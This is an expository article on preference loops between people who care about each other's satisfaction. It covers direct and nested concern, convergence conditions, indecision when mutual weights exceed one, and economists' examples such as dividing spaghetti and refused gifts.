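# Caring about each other's caring: how preference loops work and when they block decisions

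## What it means to care about another person's preferences

In a preference loop, what each agent wants depends on what the other wants, so nobody can work out one agent's wishes without also working out the other's. Such loops arise between friends, couples and colleagues who want each other to get their way. According to *On pure altruism* (Dziewulski and Woźny, 2026), formal economics took up the subject in the 1970s, when several economists began to write one person's utility as a function of the outcomes or utilities of others.

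When two people are deciding how to spend an evening, one may ask "What do you want to do?", the other may answer "whatever you want to do", and the question goes back and forth. *Taking into account another's preferences*, a post by GuySrinivasan on the discussion forum LessWrong, treats this exchange as the downside of adopting some of each other's preferences, which helps two people cooperate and probably satisfies more preferences between them. But if each waits for the other's wishes before forming their own, they spend the evening without deciding.

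### Preferences and utility functions

In economics a preference is a ranking of options. Dziewulski and Woźny require the ranking to be reflexive, complete and transitive. Reflexive means that every option is at least as good as itself. Complete means that the person can compare any two options, even if they judge them equally good. Transitive means that someone who ranks burgers at least as high as Italian food, and Italian food at least as high as sandwiches, also ranks burgers at least as high as sandwiches.

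A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Suppose A and B will eat together and have three options. One leans towards burgers, the other towards sandwiches from home, and Italian food is second for both. This situation follows one in GuySrinivasan's post, and the numbers below are illustrative.

| Option | Utility for A | Utility for B |
|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 3 | 1 |
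| Italian | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sandwiches | 0 | 3 |

Alone, A picks burgers and B picks sandwiches.

Multiplying all of a person's numbers by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, changes none of that person's choices. If A's column becomes 30, 25 and 0, burgers still come first. The same is true of gambles. Offered either Italian food for certain or a coin toss between burgers and sandwiches, A compares 2.5 with an average of 1.5, or 25 with an average of 15, and takes the Italian food in both cases. The numbers therefore have no fixed unit or zero point, so we can't yet say that A likes burgers exactly as much as B likes sandwiches.

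The choice of scale matters once A cares about B. If A adds half of B's utility to their own, burgers come to 3.5, Italian to 3.75 and sandwiches to 1.5, so A picks Italian. If we divide B's numbers by ten, B still makes all the same choices, but A's totals become 3.05 for burgers, 2.625 for Italian and 0.15 for sandwiches, so A goes back to burgers. Dziewulski and Woźny state more generally that two utility functions can represent the same ranking for one person and still produce different rankings for someone who cares about that person. They avoid the problem by working with rankings alone.

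GuySrinivasan instead proposes that the two people first put their utilities on a scale both accept, such as hours or dollars. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, concede that any model of altruism involves some comparison of utility between people, which some economists consider impossible. They limit the comparison to how one person, A, trades B's satisfaction against A's own, and make no claim about what would be best for the two together. The concern weight records that trade-off, with a for A's weight on B and b for B's weight on A. It has meaning only once the scale is fixed. In the restaurant example, the two columns share a scale.

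### Private utility and total utility

The table gives private utilities, written u_A and u_B, which measure how good each option is for a person before counting any concern for the other. Total utilities, written U_A and U_B, include that concern. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* calls these "personal utility" and "terminal utility". Terminal utility is what a person actually tries to maximise.

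Separating a person's own preferences from their care for another's is harder than it looks. GuySrinivasan imagines one diner telling the other what they would want "ignoring you", but admits not knowing how to express that phrase mathematically. After years of eating with B, A may have no clear idea what A would order alone.

Dziewulski and Woźny offer a test for separating a person's own taste from their concern for someone else's. They study a "parent" who chooses an option that affects a "descendant", and whose ranking of the options shifts with the descendant's. When the descendant is indifferent between two options, the parent's choice between them shows the parent's own taste. If one fixed ranking settles all such ties, whatever the descendant likes, that ranking is the parent's "core preferences". A can therefore test for a private preference for burgers over Italian food by imagining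 dinner with somebody who likes both equally. In the paper's setting, the descendant's choices do not affect the parent, and Dziewulski and Woźny leave the case where each affects the other to later research.

Some commenters under GuySrinivasan's post argued over whether a pleasure is larger when shared. One preferred to keep private utility fixed and let only the weights depend on who A is with, because otherwise A would need a new set of private utilities for every dinner companion. The definitions here follow that convention.

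### Outcomes, satisfaction and attitude

"Caring about B" can mean caring about different things, and only some of them produce a loop.

A may care about what happens to B. For example, A wants B to eat some vegetables and would order them whether or not B likes them. Simon and colleagues call this paternalistic altruism, because it considers the other person's outcome but not their preferences. Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, similarly distinguishes people's subjective preferences from their objective interests, and notes that one might care about both. Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, reviews models of interdependent preferences in which a person's utility depends on another person's consumption of material goods. In the simplest version, a positive weight on that consumption expresses altruism and a negative weight expresses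 spite. Caring about outcomes doesn't create a loop, even when two people do it for each other, because what B eats is a fact about the world that A can judge without first finding out what B wants.

A may instead care about B's satisfaction, that is, want B to enjoy the meal. Here it matters how much of B's satisfaction A counts. With direct concern, each person counts only the other's private utility:

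U_A = u_A + a·u_B

U_B = u_B + b·u_A

Everything on the right-hand side is already in the table, so there is no loop. *A gentle primer on caring* uses this form for any number of people, giving each person's own private utility a weight of 1. In one example, a mother gives a weight of one half to her partner and to each of her children, and one ten-thousandth to every stranger.

With nested concern, each person counts the other's total utility, which already contains the other's concern for them:

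U_A = u_A + a·U_B

U_B = u_B + b·U_A

Now A needs U_B to calculate U_A, and B needs U_A to calculate U_B. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a couple at dinner, an example they take from the decision analysts Bell and Keeney. She enjoys her meal, which makes him happier, which makes her happier, and so on without end. The loop arises only if each person cares about the other. If B does not care about A, b is zero and U_B is just u_B, so A can calculate U_A directly. When both weights are positive, the equations can still have a definite solution, provided the weights are not too large. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studies when the interlocking utilities of a whole group determine what each member prefers.

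Researchers disagree about which of the two forms describes people better. Bell and Keeney argued for counting only private values, because nested concern counts the same enjoyment more than once. Simon and colleagues prefer the nested form. They argue that if A really wants B to be satisfied, A has no reason to leave out the part of B's satisfaction that comes from caring about others. They add that people may find it more natural to weigh a partner's overall well-being than the value the partner gets from one attribute of an outcome.

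One commenter on GuySrinivasan's post doubted that humans care about each other's utility functions, and thought they care about each other's happiness and well-being instead. The commenter allowed that someone could build AI systems that care about each other's utility functions themselves. Even if the commenter is right about humans, the loop still forms, because the couple at dinner are responding to each other's happiness.

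Finally, A may care about B's attitude to A. For example, A may go out of their way for a friend who would do the same for them, and stop when the friend stops. Sobel calls this kind of preference intrinsic reciprocity and illustrates its hostile side with Paul, an executive who loses his job after more than ten years and then sabotages the company's files. On this reading, Paul turns against his former boss, Marsha, because he believes she treated him unfairly, and he is now willing to accept a loss himself to make her worse off.

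A loop can also form between the weights. If a depends on b while b depends on a, neither person's concern is settled first. This happens only when each person's concern responds to the other's current concern, rather than just to the other's character. In a model by the economist David Levine, which Sobel describes, the weight A gives to B's payoff is an average of A's altruism and B's. Both are fixed traits, so there is no loop, and anyone who knew them could calculate both weights directly.

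### Loops of wanting and loops of belief

Preference loops resemble the regress in "I know that you know that I know". Steiner (2020), in *Gricean communication and meta-preferences*, gives the example of a driver who flashes the headlights to tell another driver to check theirs. The signal works because the first driver expects the second to ask why anyone would flash, and to infer the reason. Steiner counts four layers of one driver modelling the other. The layers could continue forever in principle, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Steiner quotes, suspected that most people can keep track of only about five or six orders. People seldom need that many. The innermost layer can be a rough model of the other person, because each further layer can ignore some of the detail in the one below.

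People can safely stop reasoning about each other's beliefs after a few layers because their goals don't depend on those beliefs. A driver who reasons through two layers instead of four may predict the other driver less well, but still wants the other car's lights checked. In a preference loop, the layers are part of the goal, so someone who drops a layer wants something slightly different.

In the restaurant example, where A stops counting can change which restaurant A wants. Suppose a is 0.4 and b is 0.8. If A stops after counting B's private utility, burgers come to 3.4 and Italian to 3.5, so A wants Italian. If A also counts the next layer, the pleasure B takes in A's private enjoyment, burgers come to 4.36 and Italian to 4.30, so A wants burgers, even though nothing about the food or the two people has changed. A commenter on GuySrinivasan's post listed several such stopping points and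 was not sure there was a principled way to choose among them.

Steiner finds a similar contrast in the related problem of how an AI system could learn what humans value. Human values can be identified only within some model of humans. The natural choice is the model that humans think is best, but finding it means consulting their preferences about models, and then perhaps their preferences about those preferences. A speaker contains all the layers of a conversation, each smaller than the last. But with preferences about preferences, each step requires a larger preferrer around the previous one, and the recursion "explodes rather than converging". Steiner's regress concerns people's wishes about how to model their own wishes, so it is related to the two-person loop but isn't an instance of it. He suggests either finding a single model that is acceptable by its own standards or learning to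 stop early without losing much.

### How the pair might stall

A stall is a failure to choose, or a long delay in choosing, although some option would be acceptable to everyone. A and B have such an option, since Italian food is close to the top for both. They might still go hungry, for any of these reasons:

- Their concern weights may be so large that the equations for total utility have no sensible solution, which GuySrinivasan guessed was the mathematics behind "I don't know, what do you want to do?"
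- Each may want the other to have the better meal, so that A argues for sandwiches and B for burgers.
- Both may defer, ranking the options only by what the other wants, so that neither has a wish for the other to follow.
- Each may hold back their concern until they are sure of the other's.
- Neither may want anything very strongly, so that both feel they might as well be accommodating.
- Both may know perfectly well what they want and feel inhibited about saying it.
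- Each may be wrong about what the other likes, and steer politely towards a meal that nobody wants.

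## The arithmetic of two people who each count the other's satisfaction

With nested concern, each person's total utility contains the other's:

U_A = u_A + a·U_B

U_B = u_B + b·U_A

To solve for U_A, replace U_B in the top equation with the right-hand side of the bottom one:

U_A = u_A + a·u_B + ab·U_A

U_A is still on the right, but now it carries the weight ab. Replacing it again and again produces a series:

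U_A = u_A + a·u_B + ab·u_A + ab·a·u_B + (ab)²·u_A + …

The term u_A is A's own enjoyment, and a·u_B is the pleasure A takes in B's enjoyment. The term ab·u_A is the pleasure A takes in B's pleasure at A's enjoyment, and so on. A commenter on *Taking into account another’s preferences* compared these terms to reflections in a pair of facing mirrors. Collecting them gives

U_A = (u_A + a·u_B) · (1 + ab + (ab)² + …)

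If neither weight is negative and ab is below 1, the terms in the second bracket shrink by the same proportion each time and add up to 1/(1 − ab). The solution is therefore

U_A = (u_A + a·u_B) / (1 − ab)

U_B = (u_B + b·u_A) / (1 − ab)

We could reach the same formulas faster by moving ab·U_A to the left side and dividing by 1 − ab. This works whenever ab is not 1, even if the series has no sum, which causes problems when ab exceeds 1.

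In the restaurant example, suppose each person gives the other's total utility half the weight of their own private utility, so a = b = 0.5. Then ab is 0.25 and the factor 1/(1 − ab) is 4/3.

| Option | u_A | u_B | U_A | U_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 3 | 1 | 4.67 | 3.33 |
| Italian | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sandwiches | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

For Italian food, A's series is 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.625 + 0.3125 and so on, which adds up to 5. Both now pick Italian food over their private favourites, even though the regress is endless.

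The condition applies to the product of the weights, so one person can care more about the other than about themselves. A commenter on the post gave the example of weights 50 and 0.01, whose product is 0.5, so the series converges. The person with the smaller weight gets their way, because their partner wants almost nothing else. The commenter doubted that such a relationship could last.

### Why the loop leaves A's choice unchanged

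The factor 1/(1 − ab) is the same for every option. Dividing A's totals by it gives 3.5, 3.75 and 1.5, which are A's totals under direct concern. This rescaling doesn't change either person's choices, so when ab is below 1, two people with nested concern make the same choices as they would under direct concern with the same weights.

Another commenter on the post proved this equivalence and concluded that direct concern is the more general model, since it allows weights of any size. The economics paper *Altruism and Markets* reports a similar result. It calls agents "naive" if they value each other's consumption and "sophisticated" if they value each other's utility, and shows that the naive framework can represent both kinds of altruism between two agents.

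The result puzzled GuySrinivasan, who expected A's best choice to depend on how much B cares about A. In the formula, b affects only how large A's totals are. If a stays at 0.5 and b rises from 0.5 to 1.8, A's total for Italian food rises from 5 to 37.5, but burgers rise to 35 and sandwiches to 15, so the order stays the same. The factor magnifies bad experiences too, so at b = 1.8 a meal with negative private utility for both would be ten times as bad as under direct concern.

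The size of the totals does matter if A is choosing between companions. Suppose A could eat Italian food with B or with C, who has the same tastes as B. A gives each of them a weight of 0.5, but C gives A no weight. Dinner with B is worth 5 to A, while dinner with C is worth 3.75. B's concern for A gives A a reason to choose B over C, though it doesn't change which meal A wants with B.

B's concern can also affect A's choice of meal if caring more about A means caring less about one's own food. The equations above fix the weight on private utility at 1, so B can care more about A without losing any interest in sandwiches. Simon and colleagues instead make each person's two weights add up to one. If A gives a share s_A to private utility and the rest to U_B, and B does the same with s_B, then A ranks the options by

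s_A·u_A + (1 − s_A)·s_B·u_B

Here B's weights do affect A's ranking. With both shares at one half, A still prefers Italian food, which scores 1.875 against 1.75 for burgers. If B becomes more devoted to A and s_B falls to 0.2, Italian food scores 1.5 for A and burgers score 1.6. A then switches to burgers because B cares less than before about what B eats.

*Games with Synergistic Preferences* (Jamison, 2011) shows the same effect by applying nested concern to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Jamison sets the payoffs at 0 each for mutual cooperation and −6 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets −9. His altruist gives half the weight to their own payoff and half to the other player's total utility.

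The altruist gains 3 units of total utility by cooperating with a selfish opponent instead of defecting, whatever the opponent does. The gain is only 1 when the opponent is also an altruist. Jamison explains that defection hurts an altruistic opponent less, because they take some satisfaction in the defector's gain. It therefore takes less altruism to cooperate with a selfish player than with an altruistic one.

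The weights still depend on measuring both people's payoffs in a common unit, but the two people do not need to agree on which outcome counts as zero. Jamison shows that in the linear model, preferences stay the same if we multiply everyone's payoffs by the same positive constant or add any constant to anyone's payoffs.

Simon and colleagues show that two people's preferences can stay distinct even when each person's concern for the other loops endlessly. In their example, a couple chooses a restaurant by how spicy the food is, from 0 to 1. Privately, person 1 likes spicy food, with diminishing returns, and person 2 prefers it mild. Person 1 puts 80% of the weight on person 2's total utility, and person 2 puts half on person 1's. When the loop is solved, person 1 wants a spiciness of about 0.06 and person 2 wants 0.01, so they still disagree, but only over a narrow range.

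A ranks options by u_A + a·u_B, and B ranks them by b·u_A + u_B. The two rankings agree for every possible set of options only if ab = 1. But when ab = 1, the equations usually have no solution, because one exists only if u_A + a·u_B is zero for every option.

If each person can order their own dish, the couple has nothing to settle and does not need to compare rankings. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, study people who each control only their own action and whose actions affect others only through feelings about one another's well-being. They derive the same two-person solution. In the numerator of U_A, A's order affects only u_A, so with ab below 1, A does best by ordering A's favourite dish, whatever B orders. Heifetz and colleagues prove that the result is efficient, meaning that no other pair of orders would make one person better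 off without making the other worse off.

### Reacting with a delay, and larger groups

The equations require two totals that depend on each other at the same moment. Bergstrom (1995), in *A Survey of Theories of the Family*, makes this less mysterious by supposing that people observe each other's happiness with a lag, an idea he traces to the economist Robert Pollak. A's happiness today depends on today's meal and on how happy B was yesterday:

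U_A today = u_A + a·(U_B yesterday)

Suppose A and B eat Italian food every day with a = b = 0.5, and each starts at the private value of 2.5. Their happiness rises to 3.75, then 4.375, then 4.69, and approaches 5. If they both start in an excellent mood, at 10, their happiness falls to 7.5, then 6.25, then 5.63, and again approaches 5. Here their happiness settles at the fixed point, a set of values that satisfies all the equations at once.

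The lagged version extends easily to a family or a group of friends. Write U for the list of everyone's total utilities, u for the list of their private utilities, and A for the square table of weights, so that A now stands for a table instead of a person. The entry in row i and column j is the weight that person i gives to person j's happiness, with zeros on the diagonal. The equations become

U = u + AU

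and, if the process settles, the solution is U = (I − A)⁻¹u, where I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is the many-person counterpart of dividing by 1 − ab.

To find when the process settles, Bergstrom borrows a condition from the economics of industries that use each other's products. A table A with no negative weights is "productive" if some list of positive numbers x has every entry larger than the matching entry of Ax. An economy that meets this condition can produce more of every good than it uses up, and in a group of people the same condition means that concern weakens as it passes around the group. The condition holds exactly when every eigenvalue of A is smaller than 1 in size. An eigenvalue is a factor by which the table scales some list of numbers without changing the proportions within it, so when all the eigenvalues are below 1 in size, each round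 of concern eventually adds less and less.

For two people, the eigenvalues are √(ab) and −√(ab), so the condition is again that ab is below 1. In a larger group, the process settles if each person's weights on the others add up to less than 1, though it can also settle when they don't.

Checking each pair separately can give the wrong answer for a larger group. If three friends each give the other two a weight of 0.6, the product of the weights between any two of them is 0.36, well below 1. But the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix for all three is 1.2, so their happiness grows without limit. To prevent this when all weights are equal, each weight must be below 0.5 for three friends and below 0.2 for six.

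The equivalence with direct concern also changes when a third person joins. If the three friends lower their weights to 0.4, solving the equations shows that each ranks the options by their own private utility plus two thirds of each of the others', instead of 0.4 of each. The weights differ because A cares about C both directly and through B, who also cares about C. A set of direct-concern weights still produces the same choices, but they no longer match the weights in the original equations. Simon and colleagues point out that one person's well-being can even affect someone they never interact with.

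Simon and colleagues also simplify the problem for groups whose members care about the group as a whole. They add the group to the equations as if it were one more person. Members give weight only to the group's success, which depends partly on how each member is doing. In their example, eight volunteers each give the group a weight of 0.25, and the group's success gives each volunteer a weight of 0.05. Because all concern passes through the group, we can multiply the two weights for each volunteer and add up the results, which gives 8 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.1, far below 1. If the volunteers didn't care about the group, each would prefer to spend no time promoting its next activity, but because they do, they would all like everyone to spend about 1% of their waking hours on it.

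Families form a chain of loops, because most people care about both their parents and their children. Kimball (1987), in *Making sense of two-sided altruism*, was the first to solve this case, according to Bergstrom. Every generation gives weight a to its parents' total utility and weight b to its children's, so here both letters describe the same person's concern:

U_t = u_t + a·U_(t−1) + b·U_(t+1)

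The solution is well behaved if a + b is below 1. This is stricter than the condition for a parent and child alone, which is that the product ab is below 1, because each generation belongs to two loops. With a = b = 0.6, the product is 0.36, but the sum is 1.2.

When the condition holds, people in Kimball's solution also care about relatives who do not appear in their own equations. A person cares about their grandchildren, for example, because their children do. The weight on descendants is multiplied by β with each generation, and the weight on ancestors by α, with α/β equal to a/b. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.4, a person counts their children's private utility at about 0.44 of their own, their grandchildren's at 0.19, their parents' at 0.22 and their grandparents' at 0.05.

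Bergstrom concludes from this pattern that two generations of a family will agree about how to divide resources among generations later than both of them, because each weighs those later generations in the same proportions. They will generally disagree about transfers among the generations between them. In his 1999 paper on benevolent utility functions, Bergstrom shows that the underlying theory extends from finite groups to endless chains like this one.

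### When the product exceeds one

Now suppose A and B care about each other more than about themselves, with a = b = 1.2. Then ab is 1.44, so the terms of the series grow and it has no finite sum. The algebraic shortcut still gives an answer, because 1 − ab is −0.44 and we can divide by it.

| Option | A, direct concern | B, direct concern | A, fixed point | B, fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
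| Burgers | 4.2 | 4.6 | −9.55 | −10.45 |
| Italian | 5.5 | 5.5 | −12.5 | −12.5 |
| Sandwiches | 3.6 | 3 | −8.18 | −6.82 |

These values satisfy the equations. For burgers, 3 + 1.2 × (−10.45) is about −9.55. But dividing by a negative number has reversed both people's rankings. Italian food is the best option for both under direct concern, but the worst at the fixed point. They now agree on sandwiches, which both had ranked last. If they ordered separate dishes, A would order the one A liked least.

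In a simpler example from Jamison, two players each get a private payoff of 1 and give the other's total utility a weight of 2. The fixed point is −1 for both, since 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1. So two people who each have something good, and who value each other's satisfaction, end up with negative utility. Jamison calls this solution unreasonable.

He proposes to define total utility as the limit of a process. The players start with their private payoffs, then each adjusts their own utility to account for the other's, and they repeat this forever. In the example, their utilities grow without bound (1, 3, 7, 15, and so on), so there is no limit and total utility is undefined.

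Jamison argues that this definition follows from the reason for having nested concern at all, which is that people respond to each other's welfare. He adds that a set of equations may have several fixed points but at most one limit. When the limit exists, it satisfies the equations, so we can still use the fixed point as a shortcut for calculating it. In the two-player linear model, he allows only concern weights strictly between −1 and 1, which guarantees that the limit exists.

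Heifetz and colleagues give a related reason to distrust such fixed points. They consider people who slightly misjudge each other's happiness and then keep reassessing it. In Jamison's example, suppose each player begins at −0.9 instead of −1. The next values are −0.8, −0.6, −0.2, 0.6 and 2.2, and they keep rising. If each player begins at −1.1, the values fall without limit. The players stay at the fixed point only if they start exactly there, and Heifetz and colleagues regard a solution as implausible if small misperceptions would move players away from it.

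Their test also covers pairs in which one person likes the other, who is spiteful in return. If a is 2 and b is −1, then ab is −2. The solution divides by 1 − ab, which is 3, so it reverses no rankings. But any misjudgement doubles in size and changes sign every two rounds, so the pair never settles. Stability requires the absolute value of ab to be below 1.

Simon and colleagues think decision analysts will seldom meet these problems in practice. When each person's weights are non-negative and add up to one, ab, the product of the weights they give each other, is below 1 unless neither person gives any weight to their own private utility. But this convention excludes people who care more about each other without caring less about themselves, and ab can exceed 1 for those people.

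### Does caring too much cause indecision?

GuySrinivasan liked the condition that ab must be below 1 because it seemed to explain why considerate couples get stuck.

A commenter replied with a counterexample. Option X gives A one unit of private utility and B nothing, while option Y does the reverse. A gives B a weight of 0.01 and B gives A a weight of 1,000, so ab is 10 and the series diverges. If B counts only private utility, Y leads 1 to 0. Once B also counts A's satisfaction, X leads 1,000 to 1 and stays ahead however many terms B adds. The commenter concluded that a product above 1 does not cause paralysis, because both totals grow without limit but point to the same choice.

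The reply is correct about that example but does not settle the general case. The derivation below is not from any of the works cited here. It extends the substitution to show when the two people keep changing their minds.

Call the number of layers of concern that A has counted the depth. At depth 0, A counts only u_A. At depth 1, A adds a·u_B, and at depth 2, A adds ab·u_A. The next two layers show the pattern:

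- Depth 1: u_A + a·u_B
- Depth 2: (1 + ab)·u_A + a·u_B
- Depth 3: (1 + ab)·u_A + a(1 + ab)·u_B
- Depth 4: (1 + ab + (ab)²)·u_A + a(1 + ab)·u_B

At every odd depth, the same bracket multiplies both private utilities, so A ranks the options by u_A + a·u_B. At every even depth, u_A has one more term than u_B. Write S for the bracket that multiplies a·u_B. The bracket that multiplies u_A is then 1 + ab·S, and the weight on u_A relative to the weight on u_B is

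(1 + ab·S) / (a·S) = b + 1/(a·S)

If ab is below 1, S approaches 1/(1 − ab) as depth increases, and the relative weight approaches 1/a, the same limit as at odd depths. A may change their mind a few times at first but then settles. In the earlier example with a = 0.4 and b = 0.8, A wanted Italian food at depth 1 and burgers at depth 2. From depth 3 on, A always wants Italian food.

If ab is above 1, S grows without limit and 1/(a·S) approaches zero. The relative weight then approaches b, so at even depths A's ranking approaches b·u_A + u_B, which is B's direct-concern ranking. A therefore alternates between A's own direct-concern ranking and one that gets ever closer to B's. A's choice eventually settles if the two direct-concern rankings put the same option first, and alternates forever if they put different options first.

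Suppose A and B arrive at a theatre with one good seat left, worth 1 to whoever gets it, and a = b = 1.2.

| Depth | A's total if A takes the seat | A's total if B takes the seat | A wants it to go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | B |
| 2 | 2.44 | 1.2 | A |
| 3 | 2.44 | 2.93 | B |
| 4 | 4.51 | 2.93 | A |
| 5 | 4.51 | 5.42 | B |

A's answer flips with each added layer and never settles. B's does the same, so if both count the same number of layers, either both want the seat or both insist that the other take it. If A stops after an odd number of layers and B after an even number, they agree that B should have the seat.

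When A and B privately prefer different options, whether A's answer settles depends on the ratio of what A would gain from A's preferred option to what B would lose from it. If ab is above 1, A's answer alternates for ever when this ratio is between 1/b and a. For weights of 1.2, the range is from 0.83 to 1.2, so the two people must have almost equal amounts at stake. The theatre seat example has a ratio of 1, which is inside this range. The commenter's example also has a ratio of 1, but its range is only from 0.001 to 0.01, so the ratio is outside it. In the dinner example, if they had burgers instead of Italian food, A would gain 0.5 and B would lose 1.5, a ratio of 0.33. This is also outside the range for weights of 1.2, and both people choose Italian food at every depth from 1 onwards.

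A product above 1 can therefore cause indecision, but only for people who keep adding layers, and only when the ratio of A's gain to B's loss lies between 1/b and a. That range widens as both weights grow, and with weights of 10 it runs from 0.1 to 10. Someone who stops after any number of layers has a definite ranking. Another commenter on the post thought people don't carry out the recursion at all, in which case they would have an answer from the start.

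A third person can end the alternation, depending on who cares about whom. For a pair, the eigenvalues √(ab) and −√(ab) are equal in size, so the part of the total that changes sign at each layer grows as fast as the part that does not. For the three friends with weights of 0.6, the eigenvalues are 1.2, −0.6 and −0.6, so the parts that change sign shrink towards zero while the steady part grows. Their totals still grow without limit, but all three end up ranking the options by the sum of everyone's private utilities, so they agree on what to do unless two options tie on that sum. But if A exchanges concern with B and with C, while B and C give each other no weight, concern that starts with A returns to A only after an even number of steps. The two largest eigenvalues are again equal in size and opposite in sign, and A's answer can alternate forever.

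## When each wants the other to have the better share

Two people who care strongly about each other can quarrel in reverse, each arguing for the option that the other privately prefers. This can arise from direct concern alone, without endless layers of concern, when both people know exactly what they want.

A ranks the options by u_A + a·u_B, and B ranks them by b·u_A + u_B. Dividing B's formula by b gives u_A + (1/b)·u_B, which ranks the options in the same order. Relative to A's enjoyment, B's enjoyment therefore has weight a in A's ranking and 1/b in B's. If ab is below 1, a is smaller than 1/b, and B favours B more than A does. If ab is above 1, a is larger than 1/b, so A favours B more than B does, and by the same argument B favours A more than A does.

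Suppose the Italian restaurant is closed, so that A and B must choose between burgers and sandwiches.

| Weights | A's totals: burgers, sandwiches | B's totals: burgers, sandwiches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 0.5 | 3.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 3 | Each wants their own favourite |
| a = b = 1.2 | 4.2, 3.6 | 4.6, 3 | Both want burgers |
| a = b = 2 | 5, 6 | 7, 3 | Each wants the other's favourite |

Choosing burgers over sandwiches gives A 3 more units of private utility and B 2 fewer, a ratio of 1.5. When ab is above 1, the quarrel reverses if this ratio lies between 1/b and a. In the same range, A's answer never settles if A keeps adding layers of concern. Outside it, one person has so much more at stake that both agree. A good compromise also ends the quarrel. If the Italian restaurant reopens, both prefer it even with weights of 2, because it gives each a total of 7.5.

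### Dividing a plate of spaghetti

*Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (Bergstrom, 1989) presents the problem as a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other. Each can see how happy the other is by reading a "hedonimeter", or pleasure gauge, on the other's abdomen.

Heifetz and colleagues use a variant in which each person's private utility is the square root of the amount they eat, so each extra forkful adds less than the one before. If A divides the plate, A gives B spaghetti until moving a little more would add only as much to a·u_B as it takes from u_A. At that point B has a² times as much as A, so A keeps 1/(1 + a²) of the plate. If B divides it, A gets b²/(1 + b²).

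| Weights | A's share if A decides | A's share if B decides |
|---|---|---|
| a = b = 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| a = b = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| a = b = 2 | 20% | 80% |
| a = 2, b = 0.25 | 20% | 6% |

With weights of 2, each person wants to leave the other four fifths of the plate, so A's favourite division gives A 20% and B's gives A 80%. Any division between these two favourites is efficient, because changing it moves it further from at least one of them. Within this range, each person wants the other to have more. If A had 90%, both would want A to have less.

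In his survey, Bergstrom calls a pair "super-benevolent" when ab exceeds 1. His general result is that, at every efficient division, such a pair's disagreements consist of each wanting the other to have the better part. He introduces these pairs through nested concern, but the result holds only on some readings of the equations.

Under direct concern, each wants the other to have the better share, as the table illustrates. This fails if we take the fixed point of the nested equations literally. With weights of 2, A's total at the fixed point is −(u_A + 2·u_B)/3, so A would be happiest if nobody ate anything. If they had to finish the plate, each would want to eat all of it. Ray and Vohra discuss this sign reversal in *Games of Love and Hate* (2020), drawing on Bergstrom and the economist David Pearce, and call the solution "absurd".

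The quarrel also disappears under the convention of Simon and colleagues, in which each person's weights add up to one. In their example about spicy food, person 1 puts 80% of their weight on person 2's satisfaction, and person 2 puts 50% on person 1's. If these were weights on private utility, person 1 would count person 2's enjoyment four times as much as their own, while person 2 would count the two equally, so the quarrel would reverse. With nested concern, half of person 2's satisfaction consists of concern for person 1. Person 1 then counts person 2's enjoyment only twice as much as their own, and person 2 counts their own enjoyment five times as much as person 1's. Each person still gives their own enjoyment more weight than the other person gives it. Under this convention the quarrel never reverses, however generous the two people are.

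### Gifts that neither will accept

Refusing a gift seems to settle nothing when the other person refuses too. Bergstrom gives an example with six units of food, three for each person. If x₁ and x₂ are the amounts they eat, person 1's utility is x₁·x₂² and person 2's is x₁²·x₂. Taking logarithms preserves each person's ranking of the allocations and turns person 1's utility into log x₁ + 2·log x₂. Person 1 therefore has direct concern for person 2 with a weight of 2. Person 2 has the same weight for person 1, so the product of the weights is 4.

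| Food for person 1, person 2 | Person 1's utility | Person 2's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 32 | 16 |
| 3, 3 | 27 | 27 |
| 4, 2 | 16 | 32 |

Persons 1 and 2 each want to give the other exactly one unit and accept nothing. Bergstrom points out that no equilibrium exists if each can decide the net gift. Whatever one gives, the other wants to return it and add one unit, so an equilibrium would require each gift to be one unit larger than the other, which is impossible. If they can give only from their original three units, they stop when both have given everything away. Each then has three units again and still wants to give more.

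The equal division is efficient, so the difficulty lies in the rules for giving. Bergstrom suggests two repairs:

- Call a division an equilibrium if nobody wants to make a gift that the other would accept. The equal division then qualifies, and so does every other division that gives both people between two and four units.
- Assume that people are "selfish enough" never to want to make a gift that the other would refuse. In this example, that means weights whose product is at most 1.

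Letting people refuse works when each already owns a portion, because the refused food stays with its owner. It doesn't help with the last slice of a shared pizza. If both people decline it, nobody eats it, even though either would enjoy it and both would rather it were eaten. Each clearly wants the other to have the slice, so asking them again won't settle who gets it. They need a way to choose between two acceptable outcomes, such as taking turns.

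### When people can safely choose for themselves

Generosity causes no such trouble when each person orders their own dish. Ray and Vohra prove a general version of this for what they call games of love and hate, in which each player's utility depends on their own action and on the other players' utilities, but never directly on the other players' actions. Whenever no player in such a game can gain by changing only their own action (a Nash equilibrium), the outcome is efficient.

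The theorem applies to love, hate and any mixture of the two. It requires each person's utility to respond continuously to the others'. The equations must have exactly one solution for every combination of actions, and the feedback must not make very large utilities larger still. Ray and Vohra call these last two requirements "coherence" and also impose them on every smaller group, holding fixed the utilities of the people outside it.

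This holds for two people with linear concern because each does best by ordering their own favourite when ab is below 1, and no other pair of orders can raise either person's private utility. So if A and B wish each other well, neither can gain from a different pair.

Spite requires one more step in the argument, because A may enjoy B's loss. Suppose both weights are −0.5 and the two people agree to order worse dishes. A benefits only if B's private loss is more than twice A's, and B benefits only if A's is more than twice B's. Both can't be true, so no such agreement benefits them both.

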